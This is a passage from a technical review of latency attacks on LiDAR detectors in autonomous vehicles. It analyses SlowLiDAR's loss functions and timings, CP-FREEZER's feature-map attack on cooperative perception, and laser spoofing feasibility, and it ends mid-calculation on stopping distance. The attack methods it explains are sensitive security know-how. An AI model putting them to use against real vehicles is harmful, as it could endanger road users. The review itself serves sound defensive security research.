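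Running time also depends on how the occupied voxels are arranged. An ordinary sparse convolution produces an output wherever its filter touches an occupied cell. In two dimensions, a three-by-three filter that moves one cell at a time turns an isolated cell into nine occupied cells in the next layer. A thousand isolated cells become 9,000, while a thousand cells packed into a 25 by 40 block become only 27 × 42 = 1,134. The first layer performs the same number of multiplications in both cases, but the isolated cells give the next layer about eight times as many cells to process. Networks limit this growth with submanifold convolutions, which, as *SSCATeR* (2025) explains, compute an output only where the input cell was occupied. Backbones usually mix the two types, so some growth remains.

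Soyyigit and colleagues measured the effect in *MURAL*, using the PillarNet detector on the Jetson AGX Orin, the Xavier's successor. The dense convolutions and post-processing took a predictable amount of time, and the time to compute pillar features closely followed the number of points. The time for the sparse convolutions varied widely even between sweeps with the same number of occupied pillars, because different arrangements of pillars led to different numbers of occupied cells in later layers. To predict this time accurately, the team had to count the occupied cells for every layer before running the network.

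The assumption that a network's running time is fixed therefore fails for sparse backbones. *VALO* measured CenterPoint on unmanipulated driving scenes and found that its 3D backbone took 2.5 times as long at the 99th percentile as at its fastest. For the whole detector the ratio was only 1.34, because the other stages' times hardly changed. To double CenterPoint's average time of 288 milliseconds by slowing only the 3D backbone, an attacker would have to make that stage take about four times its average of 93 milliseconds, well beyond its ordinary range.

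More detailed point clouds also take somewhat longer to process. *RESOLVE* (2026) compared detectors on data from LiDAR sensors of three resolutions. Average latency rose by 14.6% from low to medium resolution and by another 20.4% from medium to high, or 38% in total. Some of these detectors also process camera images, which takes the same time at any LiDAR resolution, so the percentage increase for the LiDAR part alone may be larger.

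Bad weather and sensor noise had almost no effect on the running time of the SECOND detector in tests by Han, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*. They simulated rain, snow, noise, and missing or additional points at the second-highest of five severity levels, and ran the detector on an RTX 4090D, a powerful desktop graphics card. On KITTI, a standard collection of driving scenes, average latency was 12.74 milliseconds with clean data and 12.65 with corrupted data. On ONCE, a larger collection, it was 16.52 milliseconds with clean data and 16.73 with corrupted data.

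This result does not rule out an attack through the number of occupied voxels. The corruptions were random, and some removed points while others added them, so their effects on the average may have cancelled out. Peak memory use did rise, by 1.8% on KITTI and 3.6% on ONCE, which suggests that some corrupted sweeps occupied more voxels. A desktop card may also finish the sparse convolutions so quickly that fixed overheads hide the difference. SECOND also has a voxel budget, which caps how many voxels enter the network, just as K caps the input to NMS.

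No published attack seems to have tried to raise a detector's running time by increasing the number of occupied voxels. The closest work is *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of 3D Sparse Convolution Network* (2021) and its extension, *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks* (2022). Moving a point can empty one voxel and fill another, but an ordinary gradient ignores this change because it covers only the voxels that are currently occupied. The method in both papers also includes the voxels that a point might enter and gives each a smooth occupancy value between empty and full. The attack tries to make the network mislabel the scene, and the reported results concern accuracy. Because the method lets a gradient account for changes in which voxels are occupied, that difficulty probably doesn't explain the lack of a latency attack.

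How much this matters in practice also depends on which detectors companies deploy. *SPARK* (2026) notes that PointPillars, which has a simple dense backbone, is easy to speed up with NVIDIA's TensorRT software and can process up to 100 sweeps per second on small grids. Sparse backbones are hard to deploy this way. CenterPoint is the common exception, but engineers have to split it into several parts and write some operations themselves.

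### Why PointRCNN leaves less room

PointRCNN works directly on the points instead of a grid. It repeatedly selects a smaller set of points and combines each one with a limited number of its neighbours. A first stage then proposes boxes, and a second stage refines the best of them. The designers set the numbers of points and neighbours in advance, so a sweep with more points does not increase the work in these layers.

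An attacker also gains little by adding boxes. Liu and colleagues found that most implementations of such detectors propose thousands of boxes for every scene and then apply a fairly low limit. An ordinary street already produces more boxes than the limit admits, so additional ones do not increase the work that follows. But an ordinary scene leaves a PointPillars-style detector well below its limit, so SlowLiDAR can slow it down by adding boxes.

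Han and colleagues' timings fit this account. On KITTI, PointRCNN averaged 47.96 milliseconds on clean data and 48.88 on corrupted data, and 95% of the clean runs finished within 49.27 milliseconds. When they retrained the detector at full size, the small difference between clean and corrupted data disappeared.

This predictability comes with longer running times. PointRCNN took almost four times as long as SECOND on the same card, and on ONCE it took 669 milliseconds, probably because its settings for that dataset allow more points. *Super Sparse 3D Object Detection* (2023) describes the point selection and neighbour search in such designs as too slow for scenes of more than 100,000 points. An operator can lower the budgets to reduce the running time. Han and colleagues did this and also narrowed the network, which cut PointRCNN's average latency on KITTI to 38.46 milliseconds.

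Two-stage voxel detectors combine a backbone whose running time varies with the input and a slow second stage. *3D Point Cloud Object Detection on Edge Devices for Split Computing* (2025) timed Voxel R-CNN on a small Jetson Orin Nano, where the sparse 3D backbone took 34% of the time and the second stage 62%. The second stage processes every proposal it receives, so the time an attacker could add there depends largely on the limit on proposals.

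### Detectors with little or no NMS

Several current detectors remove duplicates in the same amount of time for any number of candidates. CenterPoint scores each cell of the bird's-eye view for how likely it is to contain the centre of an object. Max pooling then keeps a cell only if it has the highest score in its neighbourhood. This takes one pass over the grid, however many of these peaks the scene has. Some versions still run NMS afterwards, but only on a limited number of peaks. Detectors based on transformers often propose a fixed number of boxes, typically a few hundred, and need no NMS.

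The table compares the main designs by the work that an input can change.

| Design | Examples | Work in the network | Work in removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense grid | PIXOR, PointPillars | Nearly fixed | Varies with the number and spacing of boxes, up to K |
| Sparse backbone, then dense grid | SECOND, CenterPoint, PillarNet | Varies with the number and position of occupied cells, up to any voxel budget | Varies with NMS, nearly fixed with max pooling |
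| Points, two stages | PointRCNN | Fixed by point and neighbour budgets | Usually close to its limit already |
| Sparse throughout | VoxelNeXt | Varies in every layer | Small, because max pooling replaces NMS |

Removing NMS prevents the attack that SlowLiDAR uses, but the running time still varies. In detectors without a dense backbone, such as VoxelNeXt, a larger share of the computation depends on which voxels are occupied. In *On Exploring Input Resolution Scaling For Anytime LiDAR Object Detection*, Soyyigit, Yao and Yun (2026) describe the running time of voxel and pillar detectors as challenging to predict because point clouds are irregular.

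Some optimisations also make a previously fixed part of the running time depend on the input. *VALO* computes object attributes such as size and velocity only in areas where the detector has found a possible object, which gives a tenfold reduction in the input to the convolutions that compute them. *MURAL* does the same and also crops empty strips at the edges of the grid before the dense convolutions. Both changes speed up the processing of ordinary scenes, but many false candidates, or points near every edge, would remove much of the saving. False candidates can also slow the tracker that follows the detector, even if the detector uses no NMS, because the tracker has to match each detected object with objects from earlier sweeps.

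## SlowLiDAR: changing a point cloud to slow detection

SlowLiDAR (Liu et al., CVPR) slows a LiDAR detector by making it propose many false boxes that NMS cannot quickly discard. On the same graphics card, the attack made one detector take about 330 times as long as usual and another less than four times as long. The software that ran NMS probably explains much of this difference.

### Moving points or adding new ones

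The attacker has white-box access to the detector and can edit the LiDAR data after the sensor records it. One version of the attack moves existing points, and the other only adds new ones, up to 3% of the original number.

To use a gradient, the attacker has to trace the effect of each point's position through the grid and the network to the boxes. The grid is an obstacle in bird's-eye-view detectors such as PIXOR, which record whether each cell contains a point. Moving a point by a centimetre usually leaves it in the same cell and changes nothing. Occasionally it crosses into an empty cell, whose value jumps from 0 to 1. The gradient of this value is therefore zero almost everywhere.

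Liu and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no value with a smooth one. Along one axis, let s be the distance from the point to the centre of the cell, and X the width of the cell. The exact rule is

f(s) = ½ [1 − sign(s − X/2)]

where sign is −1 for negative numbers and +1 for positive ones. A point inside the cell is less than X/2 from the centre, so f is 1. For a point outside, f is 0. Multiplying the values for length, width and height gives 1 only if the point is inside the cell on all three axes. The smooth version replaces sign(z) with

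tanh(k · arctanh(z))

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function, arctanh is its inverse, and k sets the steepness. With k = 1, the result is simply z, a straight ramp. At z = 0.1, where the exact sign is 1, the smooth version gives 0.10 for k = 1 and 0.76 for k = 10. A larger k is therefore more accurate, but it also concentrates the gradient at the edges of the cell, where it becomes very steep. Liu and colleagues note that this makes the gradients less stable and the search more difficult.

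Voxel-based detectors such as PointPillars compute features from the coordinates of the points in each cell, so a gradient can reach the points without this substitute. The team rewrote the code for this stage, which is usually in C++, in PyTorch, a library that computes gradients automatically. But as with sparse convolutions, this gradient leaves out the effect of a point crossing into an empty cell.

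### More boxes, kept small and apart

The attack has one loss for the number of boxes that pass the confidence threshold and another for their arrangement. If the network predicts N boxes, Cₙ is the score of box n and T is the threshold, the confidence loss is

L₁ = (1/N) Σ max(T − Cₙ, m)

Raising a box's score lowers the loss only until T − Cₙ reaches the floor m. Without the floor, the search could lower the average by giving a few boxes extremely high scores. That would add no work, because NMS processes a box that barely passes the threshold much like any other that passes. The floor steers the search toward boxes that have not yet passed.

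The arrangement loss covers every pair of boxes:

L₂ = 1/(N(N − 1)) Σ max(√Sᵢ √Sⱼ / Dᵢⱼ, r)

Here Sᵢ and Sⱼ are the areas of the two boxes, Dᵢⱼ is the distance between their centres, and r is another floor. Large boxes that are close together are likely to overlap, and NMS would discard one of them early. Halving the sides of both boxes cuts their term to a quarter, while doubling the distance between them only halves it, so the formula favours shrinking boxes over separating them. Once the boxes are small and far enough apart, the floor stops the search from optimising that pair further.

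### Staying close to the original point cloud

A third term penalises changes to the point cloud. It uses the Chamfer distance, which here is the average squared distance from each point in the altered cloud to the nearest point in the original:

L₃ = (1/|P*|) Σ min ‖p − q‖²

where p runs over the altered cloud P*, |P*| is the number of points in it, and the minimum is over all original points q. The attacker minimises a weighted sum of the three losses.

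The Chamfer distance is a loose measure of how visible the changes are. Because it is an average, it can stay small when a few points move a long way and the others barely move. It also does not increase when a point moves far from its starting position but lands close to a different original point. Liu and colleagues define the problem with a fixed limit on the Chamfer distance, but their search uses the distance only as a penalty, so its final value differs between detectors, from 0.07 to 0.85 for moved points and from 0.44 to 2.48 for added points.

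They do not give a unit for these values. If the values are in square metres, as the formula and the usual LiDAR coordinates suggest, the 0.41 for PointPillars means a root-mean-square distance of 64 centimetres. A few distant points could account for most of that, but it is still far larger than the one-centimetre sensor noise the team treats as common. The team bases its claim that the changes are imperceptible on this measure and on comparison with other attacks, not on tests with people or tamper-detection software.

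### Finding starting positions for the added points

Added points need a starting position before a gradient can improve them. Most of the space around a vehicle is empty, and a badly placed point may barely affect any box, whichever way it moves. Liu and colleagues therefore scatter many random candidates and measure how strongly the loss responds to a small movement of each one. They keep the most influential points and repeat the process with new candidates.

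More rounds of this search produced more false boxes before the main optimisation began, and the search time grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The team reports box counts only at this early stage, so it is unclear how much the starting positions improved the finished attack.

The main optimisation then takes 2,000 steps per sweep, while a LiDAR sensor typically records ten or twenty sweeps per second. In *CP-FREEZER*, an attack on LiDAR data that vehicles share with each other, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) judged SlowLiDAR's handling of the grid too slow and memory-intensive for a real-time attack. An attacker could prepare an altered sweep in advance, but only for a scene whose exact point cloud they already had.

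### Six detectors on three processors

The experiments used KITTI and six detectors. PIXOR, YOLO3D and Complex-YOLO work on a bird's-eye view, while VoxelNet, PointPillars and SECOND use voxels or pillars. The team used popular open-source versions of the detectors with the NMS thresholds from the official implementations. They measured running time on an AMD Ryzen 9 3900X CPU and two desktop graphics cards, an RTX 3070 Ti and an RTX 3090 Ti. PointPillars and SECOND ran only on the graphics cards.

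The SlowLiDAR paper compares its attack with three baselines that aim to change a detector's labels: projected gradient descent, an iterative version of the fast gradient method, and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The baselines could add 10% more points, compared with 3% for SlowLiDAR. None of them raised the total running time by more than 5%, and most tests showed an increase of 1% or less. A detector can evidently make many mistakes without slowing down, so SlowLiDAR's large increases come from its objective, not from tampering with the point cloud itself.

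The paper reports rates of increase, which are the extra time or boxes divided by the normal amount. A rate of 3.12 for time means that the detector took 4.12 times as long as normal. The paper does not give the detectors' times in milliseconds, but an earlier section gave 34 milliseconds for PointPillars on an RTX 3090. A detector that normally took that long would take about 140 milliseconds under such an attack.

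The table shows the rates of increase on the RTX 3090 Ti. Each cell gives the value for moved points, then the value for added points.

| Detector | NMS software | Boxes before NMS | NMS time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | Python | 35.21 / 45.15 | 116.00 / 65.75 | 85.08 / 48.22 |
| YOLO3D | Python | 499 / 479 | 3,136.99 / 907.80 | 327.33 / 94.73 |
| Complex-YOLO | Python | 539 / 552 | 444.72 / 118.70 | 136.76 / 36.41 |
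| VoxelNet | C++ | 48.29 / 33.38 | 14.36 / 13.88 | 2.88 / 1.92 |
| PointPillars | C++ | 165.92 / 156.16 | 8.65 / 9.23 | 3.12 / 2.30 |
| SECOND | Python with GPU acceleration | 127.70 / 187.20 | 32.33 / 19.05 | 4.22 / 2.68 |

The large increases for YOLO3D and Complex-YOLO start from very few boxes. All the rates of increase in boxes for YOLO3D, including those for the baseline attacks, are multiples of 0.5, and all those for Complex-YOLO are whole numbers. This suggests that YOLO3D normally proposed about two boxes and Complex-YOLO about one, and that the team either rounded the counts or used very few sweeps. If so, the attack produced about 1,000 boxes on YOLO3D and 540 on Complex-YOLO. These are large numbers for a street scene, but the rate of increase would be much smaller if the scene normally produced twenty boxes.

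The arrangement of the boxes affected how long NMS took, as did their number. On YOLO3D, moving points produced only 4% more boxes than adding them, yet NMS took about 3.5 times as long. On PIXOR, moving points produced fewer boxes than adding them, but NMS still took longer. The arrangement loss should have this effect if moving every point gives the attacker finer control over where the boxes lie. The paper does not report how much the boxes overlapped, which would have tested this explanation directly.

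### Why PIXOR slowed so much more than PointPillars

When the attacker moved points, the number of boxes rose by a factor of 167 on PointPillars and 36 on PIXOR. Yet on the same graphics card, PointPillars took about four times as long as normal, while PIXOR took 86 times as long. This is partly because the two detectors spend different shares of their normal running time in NMS.

That share can be calculated from the published figures. Suppose that the attack changes only the NMS time. If NMS normally takes a share s of the total, and its own time rises at a rate R, then the total time rises at a rate of s × R. Dividing the total rate by the NMS rate therefore gives the share. For PIXOR on the RTX 3090 Ti, it is

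85.08 / 116.00 = 0.73

On the CPU, the NMS time rose by 168.10 times its normal value but the total time by only 4.91 times, so NMS took about 3% of PIXOR's normal running time, compared with about 73% on the graphics card. Liu and colleagues explain the difference by the network, which runs much more slowly on a CPU, so the extra NMS time adds proportionally less to the total. For example, if a detector takes 100 milliseconds and spends 73 of them in NMS, an increase of 116 times in NMS time adds about 8.5 seconds. If it spends only 3 milliseconds in NMS, even an increase of 168 times adds only about half a second.

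NMS accounted for about 36% of the runtime on PointPillars, half its share on PIXOR. Most of the gap between the two detectors therefore comes from the increase in NMS time, which had a rate of 8.65 on PointPillars and 116 on PIXOR. If NMS time depended only on the number of comparisons and no boxes overlapped, 167 times as many boxes would make NMS about 28,000 times slower. The actual factor on PointPillars was less than ten, which suggests that it processed its boxes very efficiently, that fixed overheads made up most of its normal NMS time, or that its limit on boxes removed many before the overlap loop.

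We can also check the assumption that other stages are unchanged. The share is a property of the detector on normal input, so both versions of the attack should give the same share. The table shows the shares calculated for the RTX 3090 Ti.

| Detector | From moved points | From added points |
|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 73% | 73% |
| YOLO3D | 10% | 10% |
| Complex-YOLO | 31% | 31% |
| VoxelNet | 20% | 14% |
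| PointPillars | 36% | 25% |
| SECOND | 13% | 14% |

The agreement is excellent for the three bird's-eye-view detectors, but the assumption looks doubtful for VoxelNet and PointPillars. Adding points slowed PointPillars' NMS slightly more than moving points did, but it slowed the whole detector less. This would be unlikely if only NMS had changed, and the variation between repeated timings was too small to explain it. If the 25% share is correct, about a third of the slowdown from moved points came from outside NMS.

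Moving every point may have spread the points over more cells, which would give the earlier stages more to process. But SECOND, whose sparse backbone should be especially sensitive to this, shows no such effect, so the cause is uncertain. The paper times only NMS and the whole detector. Timing the grid and the backbone separately would settle the question.

GPU timing is another source of doubt. A program can send work to a graphics card and continue before the card has finished, so a timer around NMS may also count the end of the network's work unless the program waits for it first. Liu and colleagues do not say how they dealt with this. If it affected the measurements, the true share of NMS in PIXOR's normal running time was below 73%.

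The slower network also doesn't explain every result on the CPU. It fits Complex-YOLO, which had a rate of 7.79 on the CPU and 136.76 on the RTX 3090 Ti. But in the results for moved points, the calculated share of time spent in NMS was 11% for YOLO3D and 17% for VoxelNet on both the CPU and the RTX 3070 Ti. These shares should have been much higher on the graphics card if it had sped up most of the remaining work. Perhaps these two detectors spent most of their time on steps that ran on the CPU in both cases.

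### Software and threshold settings

Detectors with NMS written in plain Python were more vulnerable, but the software may not be the only reason. All three use a bird's-eye view, while the three with faster NMS code, including SECOND with its GPU-accelerated Python, use voxels or pillars, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the detector's design. Running PIXOR with both kinds of NMS would have separated the two effects.

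Liu and colleagues also varied the three NMS thresholds and measured NMS time on the RTX 3070 Ti. The limit on the number of boxes and the confidence threshold visibly affected the slowdown, while the overlap threshold had little effect. With a limit of 3,000 boxes, the rate of increase in PIXOR's NMS time was 47.28, compared with 79.10 for moved points at the default settings. A limit of 3,000 is still high, since it allows about 4.5 million comparisons.

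Raising PIXOR's confidence threshold to 0.35 gave a rate of increase of 88.9, higher than at the default settings. The stricter threshold may also have removed some ordinary boxes, which would shorten the normal NMS time and raise the rate of increase even if the attacked time fell. The team argues that operators cannot simply tighten these settings, because doing so significantly reduces detection performance on normal scenes.

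### Sensor noise and laser directions

An altered file can place points at any coordinates, but a real sensor adds noise and sends its lasers in fixed directions. Liu and colleagues tested both constraints in software. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of one centimetre to the altered point clouds, the number of boxes fell by less than 3% on PointPillars and VoxelNet and less than 13% on PIXOR. PIXOR may be more sensitive because noise can push a point out of a cell and change the cell's value from occupied to empty.

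The laser directions mattered more, because they restrict the possible points to a fixed set of lines. The team converted the coordinates to angles and distances and moved the points only in discrete steps. With this constraint, the number of boxes rose at a rate of 90.0 on PointPillars, 23.2 on VoxelNet and 13.0 on PIXOR, which is between 37% and 54% of the rates without it.

Both tests give the number of boxes but not the running time. The effect of extra boxes on running time varies so much between detectors that the remaining slowdown is hard to estimate. PIXOR still produced 14 times its normal number of boxes, which would probably cause a noticeable delay with NMS written in Python. The paper does not explore the engineering problem of altering real laser signals.

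### Transfer between detectors

The attack lost most of its effect when the team tested a point cloud on a detector they had not used to make it. The table gives the rates of increase in boxes, again with moved points before added points. Min-max training optimises one cloud against several detectors at once, giving more weight to those on which the attack is currently weakest.

| Point cloud made on | Tested on PIXOR | Tested on VoxelNet | Tested on PointPillars |
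|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 35.2 / 45.1 | 1.7 / 0.8 | 1.3 / 3.0 |
| VoxelNet | 1.1 / 1.2 | 48.3 / 33.4 | 3.4 / 2.2 |
| PointPillars | 3.3 / 8.9 | 1.1 / 1.1 | 165.9 / 156.2 |
| Several detectors (min-max) | 8.3 / 13.0 | 6.2 / 4.9 | 7.3 / 8.0 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to differences in how the detectors convert points into a grid. The best result, from PointPillars to PIXOR with added points, was about ten times the normal number of boxes, and most of the others were two to four times. An increase of two to four times may have little effect on the running time. Adding points to sweeps for Complex-YOLO with projected gradient descent produced six times the normal number of boxes but raised the total time by only 1%.

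Min-max training produced at least five times the normal number of boxes on every detector, but the paper does not say whether the team left each target detector out of the training. If they included it, the result shows that one point cloud can affect several known detectors, which is useful to an attacker who is unsure which of them a vehicle uses. It would not show that the attack works on an unknown detector. Liu and colleagues list the limited performance of black-box attacks as a weakness, along with the small effect they expect on detectors such as PointRCNN.

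### Later work on single vehicles

No independent team seems to have published a replication of SlowLiDAR's timings, although the code is public. In their September 2026 survey, Gu and colleagues describe a retest of four attacks on NMS in camera-based detectors but nothing similar for LiDAR. The only attacks on the speed of LiDAR perception they review are SlowLiDAR and *CP-FREEZER*, and they classify SlowLiDAR's evaluation as digital. No one has confirmed the effect on energy either. An earlier survey, *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), warns that attacks on object detectors could drain battery-powered devices, but Liu and colleagues measured only time.

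*CP-FREEZER* partly tests SlowLiDAR's losses. Wang and colleagues built a baseline from the loss functions of SlowLiDAR and SlowTrack, a similar attack on camera-based tracking, and applied it to the features that vehicles exchange rather than to the points. The average number of boxes before NMS rose on all four systems tested, including from 44 to 433 on AttFusion and from 19 to 46 on Where2comm. Their own loss function reached 1,236 and 506 boxes on the same two systems. The idea of producing confident, separate boxes therefore works beyond the original six detectors, but this test gives little evidence about SlowLiDAR's ability to alter a point cloud.

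The closest successor for a single vehicle is *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025), a testing tool that makes realistic changes to point clouds. These changes should produce additional detections and so expose slow cases before deployment. The tool has no access to the detector's gradients or its NMS stage. It makes fewer than 670 changes to a sweep in a single step, whereas SlowLiDAR needs many optimisation steps and, when it moves points, can adjust all of them.

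Pham and colleagues tested PointPillars from Apollo and CenterPoint from Autoware, two widely used driving platforms, on nuScenes driving scenes with an RTX 3090. Average latency rose by up to 11.5 milliseconds, and the share of dropped sweeps rose by 9%. The nuScenes sensor records a sweep every 50 milliseconds, so 11.5 milliseconds is 23% of the time available for each one. SlowLiDAR had a much larger effect, making PointPillars take four times as long to run, but Pham and colleagues' attack required no knowledge of the model's weights.

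They also measured the two platforms on ordinary input and found that latency rose with the number of detected objects. Crowded scenes were rare. Apollo detected more than 50 objects in fewer than 0.3% of nearly 300,000 sweeps, and Autoware detected more than 20 in fewer than 0.2% of 36,000 simulated sweeps. A developer who tests only with ordinary recordings may therefore learn almost nothing about how the detector's running time changes when there are many objects.

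## Shared LiDAR data, physical delivery and the effect of delay on driving

SlowLiDAR assumes that an attacker can edit a point cloud after the sensor records it, which for a single car means breaking into its software. Cars that exchange LiDAR data by radio are easier to attack this way because they accept data from other vehicles. An attacker without access to the car's software or radio link has to create false points from outside, usually with a laser.

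### How vehicles share LiDAR data

In cooperative perception, vehicles exchange sensor data so that each can detect objects its own sensors cannot see, such as a cyclist behind a parked lorry. CP-FREEZER (Wang et al.) classifies these systems by what the vehicles send. In early fusion, they send raw points, about 4 megabytes per sweep, which is too much for the available radio bandwidth. In late fusion, they send only the final bounding boxes, which makes detection less accurate. The leading systems use intermediate fusion, in which each vehicle runs the first part of the detector on its own points and sends the resulting feature map, a grid of numbers that describes the scene from above.

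The receiving vehicle aligns these maps with its own, merges them in a fusion network, and passes the result through the detection heads and NMS. An attacker who controls one participating vehicle can therefore alter the input to the victim's detection heads by changing the map that vehicle sends, without touching the victim's sensor. The altered values need not match any points that a LiDAR could record, so this attacker is not restricted by the fixed laser directions that removed about half or more of SlowLiDAR's extra boxes. The victim cannot easily check the map, because the points used to make it stay on the sender's vehicle. Confirming the sender's identity doesn't help if the sender is a genuine participant.

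### How CP-FREEZER works

CP-FREEZER perturbs the attacker's feature map to make the victim's NMS process as many boxes as possible. It assumes white-box access to the whole system. The attack adds the perturbation after the attacker's vehicle has sorted the points into cells, so it does not need SlowLiDAR's smooth substitute for that step. The stages between the feature map and the box scores are neural networks with ordinary gradients.

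The main loss works like SlowLiDAR's confidence loss, raising the score of each possible box only until it passes the threshold. Two more terms penalise boxes too large to be cars, because these tend to overlap, and boxes at implausible heights, because a simple check could remove them. As published, both terms count the boxes beyond a limit, so they have no useful gradient. Unless the team's code uses a smooth version, the main loss must provide nearly all of the useful gradient. The paper does not test the terms separately.

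When preparing a message for time t, the attacker has only the feature map that the victim sent at time t − 1, and the victim has moved since then. CP-FREEZER uses the vehicles' reported positions to calculate how far each has moved and turned, then shifts and rotates the old maps to match. This predicts where buildings and parked cars will appear in the new map but does not account for the movement of other traffic.

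The correction mattered most for the Where2comm system. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, the attack raised its latency by 48 times the normal value with the correction and by 0.7 times without it. On CoAlign, another system, the correction increased the number of extra boxes but lowered the relative increase in latency from 99 to 87, and the paper does not explain why.

Whether the attack can keep up with live traffic is less certain. The search takes ten steps, and Wang and colleagues report 50 milliseconds per iteration, which they consider real time. If an iteration is one step, each perturbation takes half a second, during which a typical sensor records at least five sweeps. The attacker's information would then be several sweeps old, but the attack corrects for a delay of only one sweep.

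### What the vehicle testbed measured

Wang and colleagues tested four cooperative systems on OPV2V, a collection of scenes from the driving simulator CARLA in which two to five vehicles share data. They counted the attack as successful if a sweep took more than 1.5 seconds to process, a threshold from research on how much time a driver has before a collision. The table gives the average processing time without and with the attack, and the success rate.

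| System | Test vehicle's computer (RTX 2080 Super) | Success | RTX 4090 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 0.039 → 2.981 s | 99.6% | 0.018 → 1.290 s | 1.1% |
| CoAlign | 0.050 → 4.078 s | 100% | 0.021 → 1.728 s | 99.8% |
| V2VAM | 0.042 → 1.011 s | 15.3% | 0.023 → 0.478 s | 0% |
| Where2comm | 0.051 → 2.251 s | 96.9% | 0.026 → 1.040 s | 0.6% |

The abstract reports a latency increase of over 90 times, more than 3 seconds per frame and a 100% success rate on a real-world vehicle testbed. Only the results for CoAlign on the vehicle's computer match all three figures. The success rate is based on the 1.5-second threshold, although CoAlign's times varied so little that nearly all should also have exceeded 3 seconds. The factor of 90 is an average of the increases for individual sweeps. Dividing CoAlign's average time under attack by its average normal time instead gives 82.

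The computer belongs to a real test vehicle, but the team fed it the simulated scenes and messages as stored data, with no driving or radio transmission. The experiment therefore measured processing time on real vehicle hardware, but not how the car would have responded. The team also tried a Jetson Orin, which took about 0.3 seconds to process a normal sweep. They report a similar rate of increase on the Orin but do not give the resulting times. That rate would mean delays of roughly 7 to 28 seconds.

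By default, these systems pass at most 1,000 boxes to NMS. Under attack, AttFusion proposed an average of 1,236 boxes and CoAlign 1,603, so both probably reached the limit on most sweeps. A thousand boxes need at most 499,500 comparisons, so CoAlign's extra 1.7 seconds on the RTX 4090 would work out to at least 3.4 microseconds per comparison. This is slow for a card that can make many comparisons at once. The NMS software may therefore cause much of the delay, as it probably did for the most vulnerable detectors in the SlowLiDAR experiments. Passing fewer than 1,000 boxes to NMS reduced the slowdown, but increases of up to 20 times the normal latency remained.

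Feature maps seem to give an attacker much more freedom than points do. Projected gradient descent meant to cause wrong detections, not delay, still raised AttFusion's latency to 0.81 seconds on the vehicle's computer. Attacks of this kind on point clouds slowed the six detectors tested in SlowLiDAR by at most 5%.

ROBOSAC, an existing defence against false data, repeats detection with different groups of vehicles to find participants whose data do not fit with the rest. It restored most of the detection accuracy, which had fallen to zero under attack, but the repeated runs lengthened the delay, raising AttFusion's rate of increase in latency from 81 to 778.

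The victim still has its own sensors. Wang and colleagues did not pursue radio jamming as a latency attack because a jammed vehicle would return to single-vehicle perception, which has a shorter range but still works. A car that stopped waiting for a late cooperative result could also return to single-vehicle perception, if the stalled process did not keep the processor busy.

### Whether a laser could deliver the crafted points

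A LiDAR sensor measures distance by timing reflections of its laser pulses, so an attacker can create a false point by firing a laser into the sensor at the right moment. Delaying the attacker's pulse by one nanosecond moves the point about 15 centimetres further away. The timing also determines the point's direction, because the sensor fires its beams in a fixed order.

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, connected this technique to attacks on neural networks. Their equipment created about 100 false points, of which around 60 were reliable, within a horizontal angle of 8 degrees. They worked indoors and added the points to street recordings in software. None of the simple patterns they tried made Apollo's detector report an obstacle. When they combined gradient-based optimisation with a wider search, about 75% of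 attempts produced a false obstacle close in front of the car. In Apollo's simulator, such an obstacle made a moving car brake hard and kept a waiting car from leaving a traffic light. The study aimed to cause wrong detections and did not measure delay.

The number of points has grown considerably since then. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports that the best injection attack of the time controlled 99% of the points within 83 degrees, or about 7,000. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on LiDAR perception, reports that the PLA-LiDAR system can inject up to 4,200 points in any arrangement, though the benchmark's own tests of injected objects use only 100 to 1,000. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference instead of a laser and created more than 16,000 false points. Those points formed a circular wall around the sensor, but a more finely controlled signal produced the outline of a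 pedestrian.

SlowLiDAR's point-adding version adds up to 3% of the original number of points, or 3,000 for a sweep of 100,000. The best injection attacks can therefore supply enough points, but placing them is harder. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, also judges spoofing by its control over distance, pattern and three-dimensional shape, and by whether it works on a moving vehicle. SlowLiDAR assumes nearly perfect control in all these respects, and its points can lie anywhere in the scene instead of in one sector. Its slow search also needs the exact point cloud the sensor would otherwise record, which a roadside attacker does not know.

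Newer sensors make injection harder still. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), an attack on how a vehicle works out its position, requires a known scan pattern. According to the paper, the attack may be less effective against sensors that randomise their timing or mark their pulses with a signature. An attacker needs to predict the timing to choose where the false points appear.

Attacks that remove points are less sensitive to these protections. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), describes a system that tracks the LiDAR on a moving vehicle and automatically aims a laser at it. Its removal attack also works against recent sensors that use pulse signatures. For safety, the team tested removal on a vehicle running Autoware at 5 km/h, at night on a private road. Making real objects disappear is dangerous, but it does not produce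 the many separate false boxes that slow NMS.

Removal attacks of this type fire pulses much faster than the sensor does. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the basic version turns the point cloud into nearly random noise. The scattered points could slow a detector with a sparse backbone by filling many cells that would otherwise be empty, but none of these spoofing studies reports the detector's running time. No published experiment seems to have used a laser to deliver a latency attack to a LiDAR sensor.

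### From delay to stopping distance

A slow detector does not necessarily cause an accident. Gu and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on how much spare time the system has, whether a timeout cuts the delay short, whether delays accumulate, and what the vehicle does when a result is late. It also depends on the slowed stage's share of the time between sensing and acting.

The spare time depends on the frame period, the interval between two sweeps, which is 100 milliseconds for a sensor that records ten sweeps per second. If processing takes longer than that, the system must drop or queue some sweeps. Suppose each sweep takes three seconds to process. A system that drops sweeps gives the planner a result already three seconds old, which the planner must rely on for another three seconds until the next one arrives. A system that queues them receives 100 sweeps in ten seconds and finishes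 only three, so it falls further behind for as long as the attack lasts.

At 50 km/h, a car travels 13.9 metres per second. During a delay of three seconds it covers

13.9 m/s × 3 s ≈ 42 m

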